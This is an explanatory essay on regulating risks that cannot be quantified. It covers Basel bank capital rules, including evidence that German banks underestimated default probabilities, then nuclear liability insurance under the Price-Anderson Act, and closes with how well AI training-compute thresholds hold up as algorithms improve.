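Before 1988 each country set its own capital rules. Some limited the ratio of a bank's equity to its total assets, and others gave different weights to a few types of asset, according to the Bank of England's *Constraining Discretion in Bank Regulation*. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 12 countries, agreed on a common minimum for international banks in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, now known as Basel I. By the end of 1992 a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a percentage called a risk weight.

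The table shows the main weights applied to a bank with $100 million of each type of asset. The zero weight applied to governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

| Asset ($100 million of each) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD government bonds | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 20% | $20 million | $1.6 million |
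| Home mortgages | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| Loans to companies | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| Total | | $170 million | $13.6 million |

The bank needs $13.6 million of capital for $400 million of assets, or 3.4 percent. An official can check this by finding out who the borrowers are, without estimating how likely they are to default.

The Committee settled on 8 percent after consulting banks and trying out the framework, rather than deriving it from a probability of bank failure. It called some of the choices behind the weights "broad-brush judgements". It preferred weights to a plain ratio of capital to assets because they made comparisons fairer between countries whose banks did different kinds of business, made it easier to include commitments that do not appear on a balance sheet, and did not discourage banks from holding safe assets that they could sell quickly.

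The Committee also had to decide what counted as capital. Money a bank had set aside for a particular bad loan did not count, because the bank could not use it for a loss elsewhere. At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker forms of capital, such as long-term debt that absorbs losses only when a bank is liquidated. Supervisors could also let a bank count 45 percent of its unrealized gains on shares, although a stock market crash would shrink those gains just when the bank might need them.

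### How the categories rewarded risk

A loan to the safest company in a country and a loan to one close to bankruptcy both had a risk weight of 100 percent. Suppose $100 million lent to safe companies earns a bank $1 million a year after funding costs and expected losses, while the same amount lent to risky ones earns $2 million. Each portfolio requires $8 million of capital, so the safe loans return 12.5 percent on that capital and the risky ones 25 percent. The bank can double its return by taking more risk without changing its reported capital ratio.

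Banks could also take advantage of the boundaries between categories. A promise to lend a company $100 million at any time in the next two years required $4 million of capital, but a promise lasting up to one year required none. Banks responded by offering 364-day credit lines.

Some categories were also poor proxies for risk. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the capital required for a two-year loan of $100 million to a Korean bank fell from $8 million to $1.6 million. Less than a year later, South Korea needed an international rescue. European banks held no capital against the default of Greek government bonds, and in 2012 private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

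### The 1996 multiplier

Basel I required capital against borrowers failing to repay, but not against falls in the market price of the shares, bonds and currencies that banks trade. In 1996 the Committee added a requirement for this market risk and let banks calculate it with their own models if supervisors approved. A bank that did so had to estimate its value-at-risk, the loss it should have only a 1 percent chance of exceeding over ten trading days. It had to hold capital of at least three times the average of its estimates over the previous 60 days.

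The multiplier works like a boiler's safety factor. A factor of 3 is roughly enough when a bank has the size of ordinary price swings right but the shape of the curve wrong. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, a trading portfolio loses more than 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time. If they are known only to be symmetrical, Chebyshev's inequality puts the corresponding loss at no more than 7.07 standard deviations, about three times as much. A factor of 3 is not enough if the swings become much larger than in the bank's data.

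Supervisors could also test these models quickly. Losses should exceed a one-day estimate at the same 1 percent level about two or three times in 250 trading days. A bank whose losses exceeded the estimate five times faced a higher multiplier, and one with ten or more such losses faced a multiplier of 4. If the model is correct, the chance of at least five such losses is about 11 percent, and the chance of at least ten is about 0.03 percent. But a calm year provides little evidence about how a model will perform in a crisis. Trading losses in 2007 and 2008 far exceeded many banks' estimates, and in 2009 the Committee added a second calculation based on a period of severe market stress.

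### The Basel II formula for loans

Basel II, which European banks began using in 2007, extended internal models to ordinary lending. A bank could keep fixed weights, under what the Committee called the standardized approach, or apply to use its own ratings of borrowers. For a loan to a company, the ratings formula is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √ρ × G(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD] × A

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

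- K is the capital required, as a fraction of the loan.
- PD is the probability that the borrower will default within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the fraction of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.
- ρ measures how strongly the borrower's fortunes depend on the economy. The Committee set it at 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD).
- N(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and G is its inverse.
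- A adjusts for the loan's remaining maturity in years, M. It equals (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The term containing N gives the chance that the borrower defaults in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. Subtracting PD removes the ordinary losses, which banks are supposed to cover from interest and money set aside. The factor of 12.5 converts the result into a risk weight, because 8 percent of 12.5 is one.

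Here is the calculation for a company loan with 2.5 years to run, on which the bank would lose 45 percent after a default.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the economy, ρ | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Chance of default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss beyond the ordinary, as a share of the loan | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Maturity adjustment, A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required, K | 7.4% | 5.6% |
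| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |

Halving the reported probability of default cuts the required capital by about a quarter. Basel II also multiplied the results by 1.06, which raises the two weights to 98 and 74 percent. In the simpler "foundation" version, the bank supplies only the PD and the Committee fixes the LGD. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates the LGD and the amount the borrower will owe at default.

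The formula corrects the main fault of Basel I, because a loan to a risky company now requires more capital than a loan to a safe one. But it depends on a number that the bank supplies, and the bank has a financial reason to make that number small. It also depends on assumptions about the worst year in 1,000, which nobody could check without about 3,000 years of records.

### German banks' default estimates

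Germany's move to Basel II let economists test whether banks' risk estimates changed once capital requirements depended on them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45, mostly large ones, applied to use their own ratings, but they made about half of the loans.

These banks could not switch all their loans at once. They divided the loans into portfolios, and supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio before its estimates could set capital requirements. A bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. During the change, many companies therefore borrowed from two banks when only one bank's estimate of the company's PD affected its own capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company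 would default within a year.

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimated default rate was 22 to 29 percent lower where the estimate affected capital requirements than where it did not. Average estimates for loans under the model-based approach were also below the actual default rate in every year from 2008 to 2012, a period that included a recession and a recovery. Behn, Haselmann and Vig's 2015 draft puts that shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Estimates that did not affect capital requirements were close to the actual rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterward.

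The largest errors were in the loans that banks rated safest, where a small change in the probability of default has the greatest effect on capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four equal groups and recalculated the capital using actual defaults.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate compared with reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using reported PD | Capital using actual defaults |
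|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. These loans had an average risk weight of 49 percent, while the same formula would have given the loans still waiting for approval an average of 59 percent. Yet final losses on the model-based portfolios were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher.

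### Incentives and honest mistakes

Banks with less spare capital reported lower PDs for the same company, which is consistent with trying to reduce their capital requirements. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the model-based approach, an average of 8.8 percent compared with 7.9 percent, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they reported. The interest evidence is weaker, because Behn and colleagues had to infer rates for a small part of the sample, and a bank with little competition can also charge more.

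The study does not show that banks falsified their models. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the estimates for its existing loans did not suddenly fall. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform than for those made in the year before it. Loan officers may have stopped recording bad news that was hard to quantify, such as doubts about a company's managers. A bank may also win business mainly from companies that its model rates too favorably, because it offers them better terms than its competitors. In that case its estimates will be too low even if everyone is honest.

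The approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky better than the unapproved ones did, which gave supervisors a reason to approve them. But a capital requirement depends on the level of the estimates as well as their order. Under the advanced version, which gives banks more freedom, risk weights were lower and losses were higher than under the foundation version.

A supervisor looking at one portfolio could easily miss the problem. Suppose the portfolio contains 100 companies with a reported PD of 0.06 percent and a true PD of 0.53 percent, which are the averages for the safest group. If the companies default independently, the supervisor has a 59 percent chance of seeing no defaults in a year. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they had data on all the banks. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would still change their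 lending to suit the model.

### Different banks, same portfolio

Supervisors can also look for errors without waiting for defaults by asking several banks to rate the same borrowers. In 2013 the Basel Committee published such a comparison of 32 large banks, which Behn and colleagues cite as evidence that estimates vary widely even for identical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, the choice of model alone could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one point.

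The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for lending came from real differences in their assets. An investor still could not tell whether a bank reporting a capital ratio of 12 percent was safer than one reporting 10. Comparing banks' estimates also cannot reveal an error that all the banks share. The German estimates would have looked consistent if every bank had been too optimistic by the same amount.

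### Simple rules and their critics

In a speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England compared financial regulation to catching a Frisbee. Calculating a Frisbee's flight takes physics, but a dog catches one by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that when regulators face uncertainty they cannot quantify, a simple rule often works better than a complicated one because it depends less on knowledge they lack.

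Their technical argument was about overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in past data that will not recur. Behn and colleagues write that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. A few decades of lending contain only a few serious recessions from which to estimate those parameters. Banking Day's *Fewer and Simple Regulatory Ratios Floated by BoE's Haldane* reports that Haldane accepted that sensitivity to risk was sensible in principle but thought it had led to "an over-reliance on probably unreliable models".

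He also offered evidence that simple measures were better than risk-weighted ones at predicting trouble in the crisis, according to a Bank of England summary carried by the financial news site Mondo Visione. One such measure is the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. The New Statesman (2013) quotes a later claim that simple measures were "ten times better" at predicting bank failures.

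This evidence supports using the leverage ratio as a warning sign more than as the only limit. Before the crisis, most countries outside North America had no binding leverage limit, so their banks had little reason to distort the ratio, but they had spent years reducing their risk-weighted assets. Once supervisors enforce a leverage limit, a bank can meet it by selling government bonds and making risky loans, which makes the ratio a worse guide to danger.

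Supporters of simple rules consider them easier to monitor and harder to game, while opponents think a complicated world needs complicated rules (Kwak, 2012). Basel I shows that banks can game simple rules too, but supervisors can more easily see how they do it. Anyone could read the one-year limit on credit lines in Basel I, but economists needed a national loan register to find the errors in German default estimates.

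### The leverage ratio and the output floor

After the crisis the Committee kept internal models but added cruder limits. Basel III, first agreed in 2010, also tightened the definition of capital, a change Haldane praised in American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane*. The Basel III leverage ratio requires the highest-quality capital, called Tier 1, to equal at least 3 percent of total exposures. Later revisions set a higher minimum for the largest global banks. Total exposure is a crude proxy for danger, as training compute is in the EU's AI Act, but a bank cannot reduce its total exposure by rating its borrowers as safer.

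The leverage ratio and the risk weights limit different behavior. Under a 3 percent leverage ratio, the bank in the Basel I example needs $12 million of capital for its $400 million of assets, whatever those assets are. Its risk-weighted requirement would rise from $13.6 million to $32 million if it put everything into company loans, and would fall to zero if it put everything into government bonds.

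When the leverage ratio becomes the stricter of the two, it can discourage banks from holding safe assets, as the Committee had warned in 1988. In November 2025 US regulators relaxed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly because they thought it was discouraging those banks from trading Treasury bonds.

In 2017 the Committee added an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from the standardized approach. If the standardized figure is $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With capital set at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

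For unsecured company loans with a standard weight of 100 percent, the floor corresponds to €5.80 of capital per €100. In the German data, that is close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the loans rated safest, for which banks had reported needing only €1.90. It is €2 too low for the next group and has no effect on the third. The floor also applies to a bank's total rather than to each group of loans, so high weights on some loans can offset very low weights on others. The 2017 reforms therefore restrict the models as well. Banks may no longer use the advanced version for loans to large companies, and their PDs may not go below 0.05 percent. The second limit would hardly have affected the German loans, because even the safest group had an average reported PD of 0.06 percent.

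### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The European Union has applied most of the 2017 reforms since January 2025 but has postponed the new market-risk rules to 2027. Its output floor is 55 percent in 2026 and rises to 72.5 percent in 2030, with relief for some companies and mortgages until the end of 2032. In the United Kingdom, most of the reforms are due to take effect in January 2027, with a floor of 60 percent that rises to 72.5 percent in 2030. The new rules on market-risk models will follow there in 2028.

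The United States is moving further away from internal models for lending. Its largest banks now calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed to abolish the model-based calculation and use a single, more detailed set of standard weights. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the whole package would cut these banks' core capital requirements by an estimated 4.8 percent. Banks would still use models for part of their market risk, under what Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) calls a more restrictive hybrid approach.

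The proposals would make the standard weights more sensitive to risk. US banks still use a flat 50 percent for most sound home mortgages, as in Basel I. The proposals would replace it with weights based on the loan's size relative to the house's value, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). An examiner can check that ratio from the loan file and an appraisal, so the new weights would distinguish between borrowers without relying on a bank's estimate of default.

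The proposals also address part of the accounting problem at Silicon Valley Bank. Banks of its size would have to subtract from their capital any unrealized losses on bonds they might sell, with five years to adjust. The change would not cover most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses, which were on bonds it had said it would hold to maturity.

The comment period ended on June 18, 2026, and the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in late July. The agencies had not given a compliance date. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that without a date, banks' risk teams will struggle to get the money and staff to start preparing.

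## Nuclear liability and insurance without a loss record

Capital rules make a bank hold its own money against losses, but no utility had enough money to cover the worst reactor accident. In 1954 Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told Congress that the damage might exceed all the assets of any contractor or insurance company. A single accident could therefore bankrupt a company that built or supplied a reactor.

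Insurers had no accidents to study. In 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to read its records and visit its plants. Mazuzan and Walker report that the group thought a catastrophe unlikely, but potentially worse than anything then known in industry. They expected to insure the reactor itself much as they insured boilers, but worried most about claims from people who lived and worked around it.

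Philip Sporn, the president of a large electric company, said that running reactors would produce the missing data, but companies would not run them without protection from the largest claims. At a seminar in March 1956, the president of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

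### The terms of 1957

The insurers formed pools, in which many companies each take a small share of the same risk. The pools offered $60 million of liability cover per plant, although insurers had never provided more than $15 million to any other American industry. Congress built the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 around that offer. For a large power reactor, the terms were:

- The operator had to buy all the liability insurance that private insurers would supply, at first $60 million.
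- The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million of claims, an arrangement called an indemnity.
- Nobody owed the public anything beyond the combined $560 million, though Congress could vote more money after an accident.
- The operator's insurance and the indemnity paid the claims whoever was at fault, including a designer or a parts supplier. Directing all claims to one source of money in this way is called channeling.

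Nobody derived these amounts from the chance of an accident. The AEC had proposed an unlimited indemnity, arguing that no figure had a sound basis. Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee and a former insurance executive, doubted that Congress would approve one. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

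Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, then weakened the agency's case by testifying that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would cause $50 million to $200 million of property damage. Anderson asked why $500 million would not be enough. Weeks later the AEC sent revised figures of up to $900 million for a plant the size of Dresden, but the committee kept its limit. It also kept the limit after WASH-740 put the worst case at more than 12 times the new cap.

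### How the pools managed without odds

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but members of the nuclear pools started by deciding how much they could afford to lose. Joseph Marrone, who worked for the pools, described their methods in a 1971 article that Buchanan reprinted in *Selections from Nuclear Safety*. Each company chose the largest loss it could bear "with some equanimity", and in 1970 these amounts ranged from $25,000 to $4.25 million. More than 200 American companies took part, and foreign insurers carried about a third of the risk.

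A company with $25,000 at stake could know that it would survive a reactor accident without knowing how likely one was. But the limit applied to each policy separately, so unrelated accidents at two plants could cost it twice as much.

Channeling helped insurers stay within their limits. Without it, the same insurer might have to pay for one accident under the operator's policy, the manufacturer's and the designer's. Property and liability policies in the United States also exclude nuclear accidents, so a company in the pool doesn't owe more if it also insures the houses downwind. The limit for each site is also restricted to a single amount for the policy's whole lifetime, rather than renewed every year, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, which describes the present pool's policies.

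The pools still had to set premiums. They put roughly two-thirds of each premium into a reserve for losses and, if claims stayed low, returned most of that reserve ten years later. Utilities paid $2.3 million in premiums from 1957 to 1960 and got back $1.55 million. The plan was still running in 2018, the last year for which *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) lists refunds.

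Refunds reduced the cost of overcharging, but ten years without a severe accident at a few reactors was too little evidence to set the right price for a catastrophe. The pools also risked an accident before they had collected enough to cover it. They collected about $27 million in their first 14 years, a third of the $82 million of cover they were offering for each large reactor by 1970. Members would have had to pay the rest of a full claim from their other business.

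Premiums suggest that insurers still charge extra for uncertainty about the risk. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, for $500 million of cover. If insurers had no expenses and every claim used the full limit, they would break even with one claim per site about every 450 years. The risk assessments described earlier estimate that severe accidents are much rarer than that. Smaller claims, running costs and later refunds explain part of the difference, so the premium is a poor guide to how likely insurers think a severe accident is.

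### Inspectors from the insurance company

Boiler insurers had long combined insurance with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, was sending out inspectors about four decades before Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules. An inspector who found a cracked plate could save the company a claim, and an owner who refused to repair the plate could lose his insurance.

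Boiler insurers could also learn quickly whether they were charging enough. At the explosion rate of the 1880s, a company insuring 10,000 boilers would have expected 20 or more explosions a year. It could compare its premiums with its claims and see whether the boilers it inspected exploded less often than others.

Nuclear insurers adopted the inspections but had almost no claims to learn from. By the end of 1970, the pools had received reports of only 16 incidents. Nine involved transport, and none was a claim for injury or damage caused by running a licensed reactor. Marrone took this as evidence of an extraordinary safety record. It was good evidence that small accidents affecting the public were rare, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes.

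Insurers also depended on government regulation from the start. The executives who studied the problem in 1955 considered it "absolutely necessary" that the AEC's reactor safety committee, or one like it, continue its work, and that strict safety standards remain a condition of a license. They were willing to inspect plants but not to replace the licensing agency.

### Waived defenses and disputes about care

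The 1957 act guaranteed a source of money, but a victim might still have to prove that someone had been careless. In 1966 Congress changed this for severe releases of radiation, which the law calls extraordinary nuclear occurrences. In those cases, the companies involved must waive most of their legal defenses, including the argument that they took reasonable care.

The waiver makes the rule close to strict liability, so a court no longer needs the probability of an accident, which Learned Hand's negligence formula requires. A victim still has to prove that the accident caused the harm, which can be difficult for a cancer that appears years later.

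American courts disagree about what a victim of a smaller release must prove. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question look only at whether the company met federal safety standards, such as limits on radiation doses. The Eighth Circuit let two Missouri sisters, who had been living with the effects of radioactive material stored at a nearby site, rely on state-law standards of care even if the site had met the federal ones. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

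A court applying the federal standard can compare a measured dose with a published limit, while a jury applying state negligence law may have to decide how much risk was reasonable. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* reports that some judges worry about juries setting permissible doses case by case. The opposing concern is that a company could meet a federal limit that is too weak and owe nothing to the people it harmed.

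### A $5 billion accident today

In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal indemnity for large reactors with a charge on the industry. If the cost of an accident exceeds the site's own insurance coverage, the owners of all large reactors split the excess, with an equal share for each reactor. Lawyers call this a retrospective premium because the owners pay it only after an accident. Congress first capped the charge at $5 million per reactor and later raised the cap sharply.

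The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the operators of 95 reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. Congress adjusts the arrangement from time to time, and in 2024 it extended the NRC's authority to cover new reactors through 2065.

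Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $5 billion of damage to the public:

1. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million.
2. The 95 reactors share the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47.4 million each.
3. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so the owners pay about $2.35 billion in the first year and $2.15 billion in the second.
4. Because the claims exceed 15 percent of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding who gets paid first.

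The table compares this accident with one ten times as costly.

| Source of money | $5 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Charges on 95 reactors | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | None | $0.8 billion |
| No guaranteed source | None | $33.7 billion |

After the larger accident, the industry would owe about $16.3 billion and take about seven years to pay it. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate people for their remaining losses.

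### Payments after Three Mile Island

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident tested the first layer of insurance. The pools had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They asked people to return any money they did not need, and people returned several thousand dollars. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

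The pools paid a total of about $71 million, including legal costs. They made the first payments quickly, but the last lawsuits did not end until 2003. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the companies could keep their ordinary defenses. Other reactor owners did not have to contribute, because the claims used only about half of the first layer.

Cleaning up the damaged plant cost far more than compensating the public. The NRC worried that another owner might not be able to afford such a cleanup, so it began requiring separate insurance for it. Each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion in coverage, which comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities.

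### The Supreme Court and the cap

An environmental group, a labor organization and people living near two planned plants in North and South Carolina challenged the $560 million cap. A federal district court ruled in their favor in 1977, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses and tended to encourage carelessness.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that Congress could limit liability to encourage private companies to build reactors. Victims lost part of their right to sue in exchange for an assured fund, the waiver of defenses after a severe accident, and a commitment from Congress to consider further help. The Court thought licensing and an owner's fear of losing its plant would still encourage safety.

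The justices acknowledged that any figure for the cap would be arbitrary in a sense, because so much about the risk was unknown. They upheld it without an exact probability, relying on expert opinion that damage above $560 million was extremely unlikely. Three Mile Island happened nine months later, but its damage stayed well below the cap, so the accident neither confirmed nor refuted that opinion.

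### The size of the subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. How much the cap is worth to owners depends on how likely those accidents are. Suppose the worst accident at a single reactor would cost $100 billion, leaving about $84 billion above the current limit. Insurance for the excess would be worth about $84,000 a year per reactor if such an accident happens once in a million reactor-years, and about $8.4 million if it happens once in 10,000.

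The government had the same difficulty when it set a price for its indemnity. The AEC's staff thought it impractical to base a charge on the probability of an accident, but the Bureau of the Budget insisted that free protection would be a subsidy. Congress set the fee at $30 a year for every megawatt of heat output, so a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat paid $90,000 a year. By 1970 the indemnity had fallen to $478 million as private cover grew.

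That fee looks high or low depending on the estimated rate of core melts. At WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, a fair price would have been at most about $24,000 a year, even if every core melt used up the whole indemnity. At one in 2,000, a rate that the operating record could not rule out, the same calculation gives $239,000. Officials could calculate the fee from the reactor's power, but could not tell whether it fairly compensated taxpayers for the risk.

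Insurance rules for space launches depend more directly on a forecast. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the FAA sets a launch company's required insurance by calculating the maximum probable loss, up to a fixed limit. Congress avoided that calculation for large reactors by requiring operators to buy as much insurance as the market would sell.

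### Incentives for safety

Representative Chet Holifield, who dissented from the 1956 version of the bill, feared that financial protection would let companies take undue risks. He also pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" refused to cover reactors in full. Their refusal was weaker evidence of danger than he suggested, because an insurer may decline to cover an accident that is unlikely but would cost more than it could pay.

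His concern about incentives still has merit. In the $5 billion example, the owner of the reactor that had the accident pays less than 1 percent of the public's compensation, the same as the owner of every other reactor. The owner's insurance premium also depends only partly on how carefully it runs the plant. But the owner would probably lose a valuable reactor and could lose its license.

Defenders of the cap answer that bankruptcy would limit unlimited liability in practice. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which proposes similar rules for AI developers, Trout (2024) argues that a cap well above a company's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, makes more money available than an unlimited claim against a company that can't pay. A single insurance pool also has more reason to invest in safety research and advice, since no rival insurer can profit from them for free.

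Trout points to inspections by American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers send plant owners their reports and recommendations. The utilities' own insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. After one company's managers ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

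This is evidence that companies can police one another, but it does not show that insurance made them do it. Trout also credits peer pressure, the threat of tougher regulation, and the knowledge that one accident could turn the public against every plant. Insurers can lose at most $500 million per site, and the industry's obligation ends at about $16.3 billion, so neither has a direct financial reason to prevent an accident from growing beyond its limit.

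The Fukushima accident shows how far damage could exceed the American liability limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the American limit for releases from three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, which includes a separate round of industry charges for each reactor.

New reactors that produce under 100 megawatts of electricity have much less private cover. They do not join the industry's shared fund, and the federal government still covers part of their liability. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors from the developer NuScale would need at most $74 million of private insurance. Total liability for an accident there would be capped at $560 million, the limit Congress set in 1957.

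## Whether AI systems have the stable quantities that conservative rules need

The rules for boilers, banks and reactors relied on quantities such as plate thickness, equity and heat output. Legislators who want similarly cautious rules for AI need a number that an official can check and that will stay correlated with the danger.

### What a safety factor requires

A safety factor like the boiler code's is useful only under four conditions:

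- Someone can measure the strength of the part.
- Someone can measure or limit the load, in the same units as the strength.
- Engineers know which way errors and wear push the result. Rust weakens a boiler, so thicker plate is the cautious choice.
- The measured values hold from the test to ordinary use, or change at a rate that an inspector can track.

A ratio can look like a safety factor without meeting these conditions. On a space shuttle flight before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, hot gas eroded a rubber seal a third of the way through, and NASA managers described the remaining rubber as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the designers had not expected the seal to erode at all. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, quotes his view that such surprises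 are "warnings that something is wrong". Because nobody understood what controlled the erosion, there was no basis for saying that it would stop at a third on the next flight.

For AI, the ratio might compare a system's capabilities with those it would need to cause a disaster, or the effort needed to defeat its safeguards with the effort an attacker would spend.

### Training compute and its legal thresholds

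The closest AI equivalent to plate thickness is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but companies can measure it easily and forecast it early in development. They would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations works roughly this way. It was still in the July 27, 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, which also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact.

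California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, puts it at 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer uses for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover its model, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

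Operations are easy to count, but developers keep getting more ability out of each one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures this gain as the drop in compute needed to reach a given level of ability as algorithms and data improve. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the yearly gain, at roughly 3 to 4 times, while Epoch AI's survey found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times. The survey author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

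MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast later models match existing abilities. This rate matters most for a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger. Despite the title, the median of its estimates is 16× per year, and its author expects about 20×, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 200×.

The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The last column shows how long a fivefold margin, the boiler code's original safety factor, would last.

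| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time to use up a fivefold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² | 8 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 7 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 months |

The evidence for the higher rates is weak. Researchers infer them from small sets of models, often without knowing how much compute went into training, and companies can tune their models to the benchmarks (standard tests) that measure ability. A rate of 10 times a year would also imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose designs don't differ enough to explain it. Epoch AI's author thinks better training data accounts for much of the gain.

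Some methods also help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 compared with an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains work this way, developers with little compute benefit less, and the legal threshold erodes more slowly than the table suggests.

Regulators could manage a safety margin that eroded at a known rate. Military boiler inspectors allow for twice the corrosion they expect before the next inspection, and an AI regulator could similarly lower a compute threshold on a schedule. But published estimates of the rate vary so widely that a fivefold margin would last 17 years at one extreme and less than four months at the other.

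### A better model trained with less compute

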